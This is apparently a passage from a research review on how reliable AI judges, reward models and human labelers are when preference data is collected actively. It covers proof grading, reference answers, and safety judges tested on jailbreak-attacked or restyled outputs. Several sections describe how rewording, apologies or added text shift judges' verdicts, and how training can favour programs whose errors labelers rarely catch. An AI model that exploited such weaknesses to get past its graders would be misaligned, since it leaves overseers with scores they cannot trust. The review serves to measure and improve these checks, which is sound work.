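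Non-experts can judge responses well if they have the right reference material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters without specialist legal knowledge judged a model's answers to questions about statutes. They were given an official answer and the relevant documents for each question, and their kappa was 0.88. Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so the raters could have made the same mistakes, but that is less likely when they compare the model's answer with an official one than when they work out the law from scratch.

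Few recent studies give the same difficult outputs to experts and non-experts, so Hosking and colleagues' comparison remains useful despite its age. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained experts and members of the public rarely chose opposite winners. That result is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' comparison, because people can agree about which response is better overall without noticing the same factual errors.

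### AI judges on questions they can't answer

Researchers can measure an AI judge's competence directly by asking it to answer the question first. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Six models answered them, and experts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one.

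The table gives kappa between three of the judges and the experts on this task. Each judge had no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer as the reference.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
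| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If GPT-4o never called a tie, a kappa of 0.16 would mean that it chose correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given an expert's answer, Llama judged almost as well on questions it had got wrong as on the others. The expert's answer would have helped less if those questions were hard to grade mainly for reasons other than the judge not knowing the answer, such as ambiguous wording, though these may also contribute.

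The expert's answer has to be right, though. Across all five judges, correct references raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.69, while references that the researchers had edited to contain mistakes reduced it to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the GPT-4 references that came with the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. The experts who marked the answers had the reference too, so part of the improvement may come from experts and judges checking against the same text.

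Judges that lack the correct answer can still agree with one another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on models' use of software tools, pairs of judges agreed 79.1% of the time when they had the correct answer and 92.6% when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher agreement to the prompt narrowing the range of verdicts, not to real consensus. Judges may also be too generous when they have nothing to compare a response with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

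*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automated judge made on health questions. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Using a panel of judges may therefore not reveal when a question is beyond all of them.

### What JudgeBench scores show now

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to judge answers to it. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a correct response with an incorrect one to the same question. The set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same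 model, so differences in style give a judge little help.

Tan and colleagues reported that, at launch, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. They showed each judge every pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so a score near 50% can still reflect some ability.

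Newer models do far better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. These figures leave out ties and use one verdict per pair, so they aren't directly comparable with the original scores. But the study scored GPT-4o under the same rules, and the best judges made about 90% fewer errors than it did.

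This doesn't show that the best models can judge work beyond their competence. Tan and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o found difficult, and a stronger judge can often solve them and see which response has the right answer. Some of the questions and answers may also have been in the newer models' training data. To test whether the newer models judge worse when a response exceeds their competence, researchers would need new pairs built from questions those models get wrong.

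### Grading proofs

Proofs make a harder test because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave 48 solutions that mostly look right but deserve different scores from 0 to 7. Two experts who graded them were within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The set is small, but its solutions resemble the proof about primes in the table above because they are ordinary text with flaws that take skill to find.

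When AI judges misgrade proofs, they tend to be too generous. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed about 70% of those they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but its scores were still up to 0.18 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

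*RefGrader* (2025) found a similar pattern in competition proofs. AI graders gave too much credit to weak and partly correct proofs but were more accurate on those that deserved 5 points or more. By contrast, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader with reference solutions and marking schemes that was too harsh about as often as too lenient. It still sometimes trusted elaborate but invalid arguments and treated false claims as missing details. For example, one proof relied on a function never being negative, which simple counterexamples disprove.

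When judges are given a correct solution, a cheap model can decide whether a proof passes nearly as well as a stronger one. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave five models 200 proofs together with correct solutions. The cheap open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 85.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7. A judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were still about 0.7. In other work Grayzel cites, judges had no reference solution, and the cheap models trailed by about 10% in accuracy.

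The frontier models' scores tracked the human scores more closely than the cheap models' did, so a stronger judge may still be better at comparing two flawed proofs. When Grayzel accepted a proof only if all three cheap judges passed it, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. Training a model on those verdicts would reward the errors that all three judges miss.

Very high correlations between AI and human graders can hide such errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, reports correlations of 0.96 on its easier problems and 0.93 on its harder ones, but these compare the average scores of 14 models. With 840 solutions in total, each average covers about 30 proofs. If grading errors are random, with a standard deviation of two points per proof, the error in an average of 30 is only about 0.4 points. That is accurate enough to rank models,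 but a preference label depends on one or two responses. The paper recommends human verification when individual grades have to be accurate.

### When is checking easier than solving?

The usual reply to these worries is that labelers only need to check a response, not produce it. For example, factoring a large number can be extremely hard, but multiplying the factors to check the answer is easy. If most tasks were like this, labelers could supervise models much more capable than themselves.

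The evidence supports this best when the labeler has a trusted answer. With one, Krumdick and colleagues' judges could grade answers to questions they had failed, and Grayzel's cheap judges could do about as well as expensive ones. A good rubric also helps. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised an AI judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63, and in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), judges with rubrics reached a kappa of about 0.72 with experts. In all these cases, though, someone competent had already solved the problem or decided what a good solution must contain. An active pipeline can reuse one reference answer for every pair of responses to the same prompt, but it still needs an expert for each new prompt.

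Checking can also be easy when the labeler has the evidence that a response depends on. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model replies that the passages it retrieved don't say. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once it could see the passages, it found a price range of $100–$300 per square foot and flagged the error. A more capable judge can't make up for missing evidence of this kind. On one benchmark of claims with source documents, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. The worst judge with the source reached 0.775. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones.)

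A reference answer is much less useful when many responses are acceptable. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge a correct reference summary without the article was no better than showing it nothing extra. Showing both removed most of the precision gained from the article alone, perhaps because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

Giving AI judges software tools has mixed results. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on records of AI systems carrying out long tasks on a computer. When the judges could inspect the records with tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

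Wen and colleagues' programmers also had tools, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. One failed test proves a program wrong, but a wrong program can still pass many tests. If a program fails on 10% of inputs, three random tests have a 27% chance of catching the error, while 34 tests, the average number in the benchmark, have a 97% chance. Training can make errors harder to catch by favoring programs that fail only on inputs labelers rarely try. As with programs, a labeler can reject a proof after finding one error, but must check every step before accepting it.

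There is little support for the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one when the judge has no reference, evidence or decisive test. Krumdick and colleagues' judges were mostly somewhat better than chance at picking the correct answer to questions they had got wrong. But a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt, so this could reflect inconsistent solving rather than a separate ability to check. The comparison was also easier than it would be in practice, because exactly one response was correct. When both are wrong, finding an error in one doesn't settle which is better.

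If an ensemble's uncertainty is the same for the limerick and the drug plan, a selection rule may rank them equally, even though a labeler can settle the limerick with a calculator and can only guess about the drug plan.

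## Do AI judges hold up on kinds of output they were not tested on?

Some AI judges stay accurate on kinds of output they were not tested on and others don't, and a judge's score on a standard test set doesn't show which ones will. One recent paper concludes that safety judges do little better than chance under realistic conditions. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the researchers labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

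To validate a judge, developers usually have people label a few hundred outputs, run the judge on the same outputs and count how often its labels match theirs. If the labels match often enough, they use the judge on far more outputs than people could check. The test result applies only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs, which may come from a different model, cover other topics or have another style. Active collection makes such differences more likely, since several selection rules favor outputs unlike those that already have labels.

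Most of the evidence comes from safety judges, which mark a single output as harmful or harmless. Preference labels compare two outputs, so these results are only a rough guide to how well an AI judge would label preferences.

### Four safety judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four open judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 of HarmBench's requests, either directly or with one of four attacks (methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). People rated outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Raters considered whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

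The researchers scored the judges on 2,746 of the 6,642 labeled outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges' average accuracy was not much higher (the paper gives 57% in one place and 53% in another). It varied with the attack, the model and the topic. On direct requests, for example, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

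That 13-point difference is less certain than it looks. The 20 combinations of model and attack have about 137 outputs each on average, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four points. The difference is only about twice its own standard error, and the researchers picked it as an example from many comparisons.

Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an output harmful would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The judges also made many of the same mistakes. On outputs that three judges had all misjudged, the fourth judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%.

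The paper suggests that attacks produce distorted, improbable text that judges haven't seen before. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't check whether judges did worse on the less probable outputs.

### What labeling only flagged outputs does to the result

Most attacks fail, and labeling thousands of refusals would have been expensive. The researchers therefore ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on all the outputs and had people label only those it flagged as harmful.

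Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are harmful, and a judge mislabels 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 190 of the harmful outputs and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 190 of its 680 flags (28%) are correct, although it labels 95% of all outputs correctly. On a test set that was half harmful, 95% of its flags would have been correct.

The share in the study is similar. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside 1,437, apparently with the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs swapped.) A fairly accurate judge would produce a similar share when harmful outputs are rare, so the low share does not show that StrongREJECT is a bad judge.

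Balancing the classes fixes part of this problem. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, a judge can't score well by calling everything harmless, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. But every harmless output in the balanced set is still one that StrongREJECT wrongly labeled harmful, because balancing doesn't add the harmless outputs it labeled correctly.

Suppose a second judge also has a 5% error rate in each direction, but repeats 80% of the first judge's false alarms. On a balanced set of flagged outputs, it labels 95% of the harmful ones correctly but only 20% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 57.5%. On a balanced sample of all outputs, its accuracy is 95%. The near-chance results could therefore mean that the four judges are nearly useless on these outputs, or that they are much more accurate but share many of StrongREJECT's false alarms. We can't tell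 which without labels for a sample of the unflagged outputs.

An overlap of 80% may be too high for some of the judges. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), StrongREJECT and two versions of Llama Guard barely agreed on another set of outputs, with kappas of 0.10 to 0.12. The paper attributes this to their different criteria, since StrongREJECT checks for compliance and Llama Guard checks for listed categories of harm. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also looked for compliance, so some of Llama Guard's apparent mistakes may come from its different definition of harm.

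The way the study selected outputs makes it a poor measure of how judges do on attacked outputs in general, but the selection resembles active collection, where one model's scores also determine which outputs another model labels. If a selection rule finds responses that the reward model overrates, and the AI judge overrates them for the same reasons, the judge will be much less accurate on the selected pairs than on random ones.

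The human labels give some evidence that people cope better. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people who had passed a ten-question quiz to label the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether the output was harmful. With 90 checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 88% to 98%.

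Trained people can evidently apply a definition of harm consistently to outputs that AI judges label badly. But the comparison is unfair to the judges, because the filter selected outputs that an AI judge had flagged, including many that had fooled it, and didn't select outputs that fool people. The labelers had also been taught the researchers' definition. There was no matching check on ordinary outputs, so it isn't clear whether people find attacked outputs harder to label.

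Labeling mistakes explain only part of the judges' low scores. If 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless outputs were mislabeled, about 19% of the outputs labeled harmful would be harmless, because harmless outputs are much more common. A perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set.

### Same content, different style

A more direct way to test a judge is to change an output's style while keeping its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs as bullet points, news reports and stories. People's new labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels 99–100% of the time.

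The table shows how four judges did on the original outputs and on the stories.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83% → 75% | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% → 63% | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% → 90% | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 93% → 91% | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |

The paper's main result is the 24-point rise for HarmBench's classifier, but that amounts to 12 of 50 outputs. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard lost only two points of accuracy, and all four judges did slightly better with bullet points.

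The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms on them, so the story style seems to have made them more lenient. If a preference judge had the same tendency, the leniency would mostly cancel out when both responses were stories. It would matter when one response was a story and the other a list, and a rule that selects varied responses will produce more pairs like that.

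Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 AI judges pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology added at the start of one, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the response with the apology almost every time, which is the source of the paper's often-quoted 98% figure.

In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and with Command R as the judge, the win rate fell by 8 points. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points.

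The results of the two tests are consistent if judges slightly prefer apologies. If an apology adds 0.1 to a response's score and the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, the apology decides every exact tie but changes nothing when the other response is better by more than 0.1. Selecting for near ties should therefore increase the influence of such small preferences on the labels.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust. If 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can often agree with people just by detecting apologies. Its accuracy will fall on a set where safe responses contain no apologies.

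Better judges have smaller biases of this kind, but they still have some. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), swapping the order of two responses changed 32% of verdicts for a small Qwen model and 12–15% for four much more accurate MiniMax models.

### Is it the style, or just noise?

AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same output. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to judges 50 times and found that verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of the questions. If a study compares one verdict on an original output with one on a rewritten version, this noise can easily look like an effect of style.

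In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on essays to be graded from 1 to 6 (Persuade) and on two sets of outputs to be given a yes-or-no safety verdict (HarmBench and FORTRESS). They conclude that changes in layout, such as extra spaces and blank lines, reduce judges' reliability more than paraphrasing does. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected answer, averaged over the judges.

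| Test set | Layout changed, three versions | Paraphrased | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 35%, 40%, 52.5% | 60% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench | 50%, 55%, 62% | 72% | 68% |
| FORTRESS | 72.5%, 80%, 82.5% | 57.5% | 83% |

The judges did about as badly on the unchanged essays as on those with layout changes, so the essay results don't show that layout matters. Layout may have affected the judges' performance on HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt their performance most, contrary to the general conclusion. Each test used only about ten items, so one item changes a single judge's result by about ten percentage points, and few of these differences are meaningful.

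Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, dealt with noise more carefully. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 300 harmful outputs and 300 refusals, without changing the original text. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the judge gave conflicting verdicts on the same unchanged output. One annotator checked 145 of the altered outputs and found the original content intact in all of them, and a second, who saw 40, agreed.

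Added text that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for every other language-model judge. Added text that also made a new claim flipped more verdicts, but only for some judges. One such addition flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful outputs and 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. No addition affected gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety model from OpenAI, by more than the model's own noise.

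Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict only reduced these mistakes from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of them were systematic. A different grading prompt, which told the judge to ignore tone and framing, reduced them to 1.7%.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts when new context or a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing standards. A developer can't assume that a judge will handle an unfamiliar kind of output correctly just because the prompt explains how.

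### Reward models and reworded responses

Reward models have similar weaknesses, which matters because selection rules rely on their scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The changes, such as adding quotation marks to both responses, should not affect which one is better.

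The clearest result comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution gives its final answer in a box and every wrong one gives it under an "Answer" heading. When researchers swapped the two formats, the judges' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had evidently come from recognizing the format.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 21 percentage points on average across all the changes, depending on the type of task. But many of the changes, such as prompts written in a simple cipher or typos in a third of the words, would rarely appear in a labeling pipeline. When a language model paraphrased the text, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points. That is probably closer to what happens with unusual but readable responses, although some paraphrases may have changed the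 meaning slightly.

To reduce the problem, they trained another reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response y with human score s and paraphrase y′, training minimizes the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

The first term makes the score match the human rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the two versions, and α sets the size of the penalty. This needs no extra human labels because a language model writes the paraphrases.

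On ordinary conversations, changing the text lowered the robust reward model's accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for the standard model. The drop was also smaller for changes other than paraphrasing, even though the robust model had not seen those changes in training. However, the robust model was 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original text, and on safety questions it was slightly less accurate than the standard model even on the changed text. When each reward model was used to improve a language model's responses, an AI judge preferred the responses produced with the robust model in up to 59% of cases.

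The reward model that simulated the labelers in Asghari and colleagues' experiments may have the same weakness. If its scores depended on wording, the experiments treated differences in wording as differences in quality.

### Does a judge's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy; for example, it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns 80% confidence. AI judges tend to be overconfident, and their confidence often doesn't drop on new kinds of output. If a judge's confidence dropped when its accuracy did, a pipeline could limit the harm by giving its labels less weight.

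Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine safety judges and found that several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The researchers sorted verdicts into groups by confidence and measured

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A single judge's calibration error varied widely with the model whose responses it was judging. WildGuard's was 9% on responses from Qwen and 37% on those from Koala, an older chatbot. Its F-score for finding harmful responses was also worse on Koala, at 82% compared with 91% on Qwen. The calibration error rose because WildGuard's confidence did not fall in step with its accuracy.

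The original Llama Guard is an exception to this pattern. Its calibration error was lowest, at 10.5%, on responses from Llama 2, where its F-score was also lowest. Both can be low at once because a judge can have a low F-score and still be accurate overall if few responses are harmful.

Developers often correct a judge's overconfidence with a formula fitted to labeled examples. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a correction still works on a new task. They had 13 judges estimate the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, from mathematics to summarization, then fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another.

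Platt scaling, a common correction, made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases when it was fitted on labels from the old task. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did so in 13% of cases with the same kind of labels. Fitting on just 16 labels from the new task lowered the rates to 12% for Platt scaling and 9% for temperature scaling. The paper highlights the drop from 34% to 9%, but that comparison changes both the method and the labels. Switching to the simpler method alone helped about as much as collecting new labels.

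Temperature scaling replaces a stated probability p with

sigmoid(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

A T above one pulls every probability toward 50% without changing which answers the judge rates as more likely to be correct. With the 16 new labels, this correction reduced the judges' average squared error from 0.414 to 0.243. It removed most of the false confidence, but the resulting probabilities were hardly more useful than those of a judge that always gave 50%, which would score 0.25. These averages cover eight small judges, with at most 7 billion parameters each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, scored 0.232 before any correction, and Platt scaling fitted on other tasks made its score worse on average.

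*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge's known error rates can be used to correct an overall score even when the share of correct answers changes, provided its error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which those error rates change. A judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. These probabilities are accurate on the old task but reversed on the new one, where answers rated at 75% are correct only 25% of the time. Half of all answers are correct on both tasks, and the judge gives the same mix of probabilities, so a developer could notice the change only by checking individual verdicts against labels from the new task.

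## Does active selection still pay if labels are worst where it samples?

Active selection usually still helps, as long as labelers are right clearly more often than wrong on the selected pairs. Mistakes shrink its advantage but rarely eliminate it in simulations. In Hachey and colleagues' astronomy experiment, active selection reduced the amount of text that needed labeling by more than a third, even though people agreed less on the sentences it favored. Selection can do harm when most labelers are wrong about the same pairs, because each extra label then reinforces the mistake. In experiments with language models, selection rules have sometimes done better than random selection and sometimes worse, and labeling mistakes are only one possible reason for the mixed results.

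### What a label is worth

Suppose a reward model gives each response in a pair an even chance of being better, and a labeler picks the better one with probability p. The label then provides

information = 1 − H(p) bits

where H is the entropy from the formula for information gain. The table also shows how often a majority of three such labelers is right if their mistakes are independent.

| Labeler's accuracy | Information per label | Accuracy of a majority of three |
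|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 99% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 97% |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 78% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 65% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 35% |

Labelers who are right 40% of the time provide as much information as labelers who are right 60% of the time, but to use it, a developer has to know that the first group is usually wrong and reverse its labels. Otherwise, adding more of those labels moves the developer's conclusions further from the truth.

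A standard bound on the number of labels needed to decide which output in a pair is better grows as 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the labelers' accuracy. The bound is 16 times larger at 60% accuracy than at 90%, and the real difference can be greater. A majority vote of three labelers with 90% accuracy is right 97% of the time, and matching that takes nearly 90 labelers with 60% accuracy.

A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of pairs, though, so it doesn't need to settle every one, and the more useful comparison is with what the same label would have provided on another pair. If the reward model already predicts the winner of an ordinary pair with a well-founded 95% confidence, a labeler with 90% accuracy provides about 0.12 bits, since the label will probably just confirm the prediction. If active selection instead picks a pair where the model gives each response a 50% chance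 of winning, the label provides more information than that until accuracy falls to about 70%. At 60% accuracy on the selected pair, labeling the ordinary pair is four times as informative.

Active selection can tolerate less labeling error early in training, when the reward model is uncertain about nearly every pair. Even with perfect labels, a hard pair would then improve the model only about as much as an easy one, so any loss of accuracy makes the hard pair a worse choice.

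### When a rule expects better labelers than it has

A selection rule designed for accurate labelers overrates pairs whose odd wording makes labelers less accurate, and it may also select those pairs repeatedly. Suppose the rule is set for 95% accuracy, labelers actually reach 60%, and the same pair can be sent out until one response leads by two votes. If the first two labels agree, the learner assigns a 99.7% probability to their verdict and moves on. If they disagree, the probability returns to 50% and the pair goes back to the top of the ranking. Two labels disagree 48% of the time at 60% accuracy, compared with less than 10% of the time at 95%. The pair therefore needs 3.8 labels on average, instead of 2.2 at 95% accuracy. Despite the assigned probability of 99.7%, the final verdict is right only 69% of the time, or 31% if a shared bias lowers the labelers' accuracy to 40%.

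A pipeline that labels each pair only once can get stuck in a similar way. If labelers contradict one another on a few oddly worded responses, the ensemble may stay uncertain about all responses of that kind, and the rule will keep selecting more of them.

Some research on noisy labelers leaves this problem out. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), for example, gives its annotator the same error rate on every item. Relabeling works well when errors are random. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method that chooses in each round between labeling new items and relabeling old ones. In its tests, relabeling appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong.

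*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) instead uses an error rate that rises with both the labeler's general inaccuracy and the model's uncertainty about an item. This is closer to the concern that labels are worst where active selection samples, but it assumes that whatever confuses the model also confuses people, which isn't always true.

### Searching where labelers are least reliable

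In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) analyze labelers who make more mistakes and decline to answer more often where the learner most needs labels. In the simplest version, the learner estimates a single threshold. For example, a developer might want to know how much longer a response can get before people stop preferring the extra detail. Let x be the added length, scaled from 0 to 1, and let θ be the point at which people switch to the shorter response. Pairs with x close to θ are near ties, so their labels are unreliable, but labels on pairs with x far from θ can't locate it precisely.

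Yan and colleagues describe the labeler with three conditions, in which Δ is the distance from θ:

- Condition 1: the labeler declines at least as often close to θ as further away and, when answering, is right at least half the time.
- Condition 2: the labeler declines with a probability of at most 1 − f(Δ), where f never decreases with distance, and answers wrongly with a probability of at most ½ × (1 − CΔ^β). The larger β is, the closer the labels near θ can be to coin flips.
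- Condition 3: the labeler declines with a probability of exactly 1 − f(Δ), and f falls by at least some fixed fraction whenever the distance shrinks by a third. This rules out a flat stretch around θ.

Their algorithm resembles a binary search. It keeps an interval that should contain θ and repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. If people clearly prefer the longer response at the quarter point, θ must be to the right of it, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It can reach the same conclusion without looking at the labels. If people are clearly more likely to answer at the quarter point than at the midpoint, θ is closer to the midpoint and therefore to the right of the quarter point. The same tests at the three-quarter point can rule out the last quarter.

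Under conditions 1 and 2, the number of queries needed to find θ to within ε is at most, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2)

Under conditions 1 and 3, it is only

1 / f(ε/2)

If f(Δ) = Δ and β = 1, an answer that is ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many queries under the first bound and about ten times as many under the second. Yan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that other algorithms can't do much better in the worst case. Their algorithm doesn't need to know β or f in advance.

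The improvement comes entirely from the refusals. If a labeler declines 70% of the time at a distance of 0.09 from θ, 90% at 0.01 and 99% at 0.0001, the learner can infer from the rising rate that it is getting close, even if every label it receives is useless. If the labeler instead declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner can't use the rate to locate θ within that range and has to rely on the noisy labels.

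Yan and colleagues also compare two labelers who are unsure equally often. With probability 1 − Δ, one guesses at random and the other declines to answer. Finding θ to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 queries to the guesser but 100 to the one who declines, because declining, unlike guessing, can't mislead the learner. Annotation forms without a tie option, such as those for HelpSteer, make people guess when they would otherwise have declined.

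In this problem, random selection also depends on the unreliable labels near θ. Only about 2% of random queries would fall within 0.01 of θ, so learning as much there would take roughly fifty times as many queries. Active selection therefore helps even if labels near θ are barely better than coin flips. It would stop helping if people were usually wrong there, which condition 1 excludes.

The argument also depends on getting a fresh answer each time. If an annotator doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium, asking ten times will produce ten refusals. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, treat refusals as permanent and count them against the labeling budget. One of their two rules estimates the chance r that the labeler will decline each item, and selects the item with the largest value of

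1 − r² − (1 − r)² × (sum of the squared label probabilities)

For an item with two equally likely labels, this quantity is 0.50 if the labeler always answers, peaks at 0.67 when the probability of refusal, r, is one third, and falls to zero if the labeler never answers. The rule therefore avoids subjects the labeler is known not to answer, but risks some refusals in order to learn which subjects those are. The model assumes every label given is correct, so it can't represent a labeler who confidently approves a wrong proof.

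### Labels wasted on ties

Near ties can use up a labeling budget even if nobody makes a mistake. Many active learning algorithms keep requesting labels on an item until there is enough evidence to tell which label is more likely, which never happens if people are evenly split.

Zhu and Nowak (2022) call this behavior noise-seeking in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*. They prove that, for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every noise-seeking learner has excess error of at least order 1/B. Their algorithm reaches a far smaller error on the same problem with the same budget.

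Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the probability of each label. It stops asking about a pair if the range excludes 50%, because the more likely label is then clear. It also stops if the whole range lies in a narrow band around 50%, such as 45–55%, because it then hardly matters which label the learner predicts. Narrowing the range that far using only one pair's labels would take about 400 of them, so the learner has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

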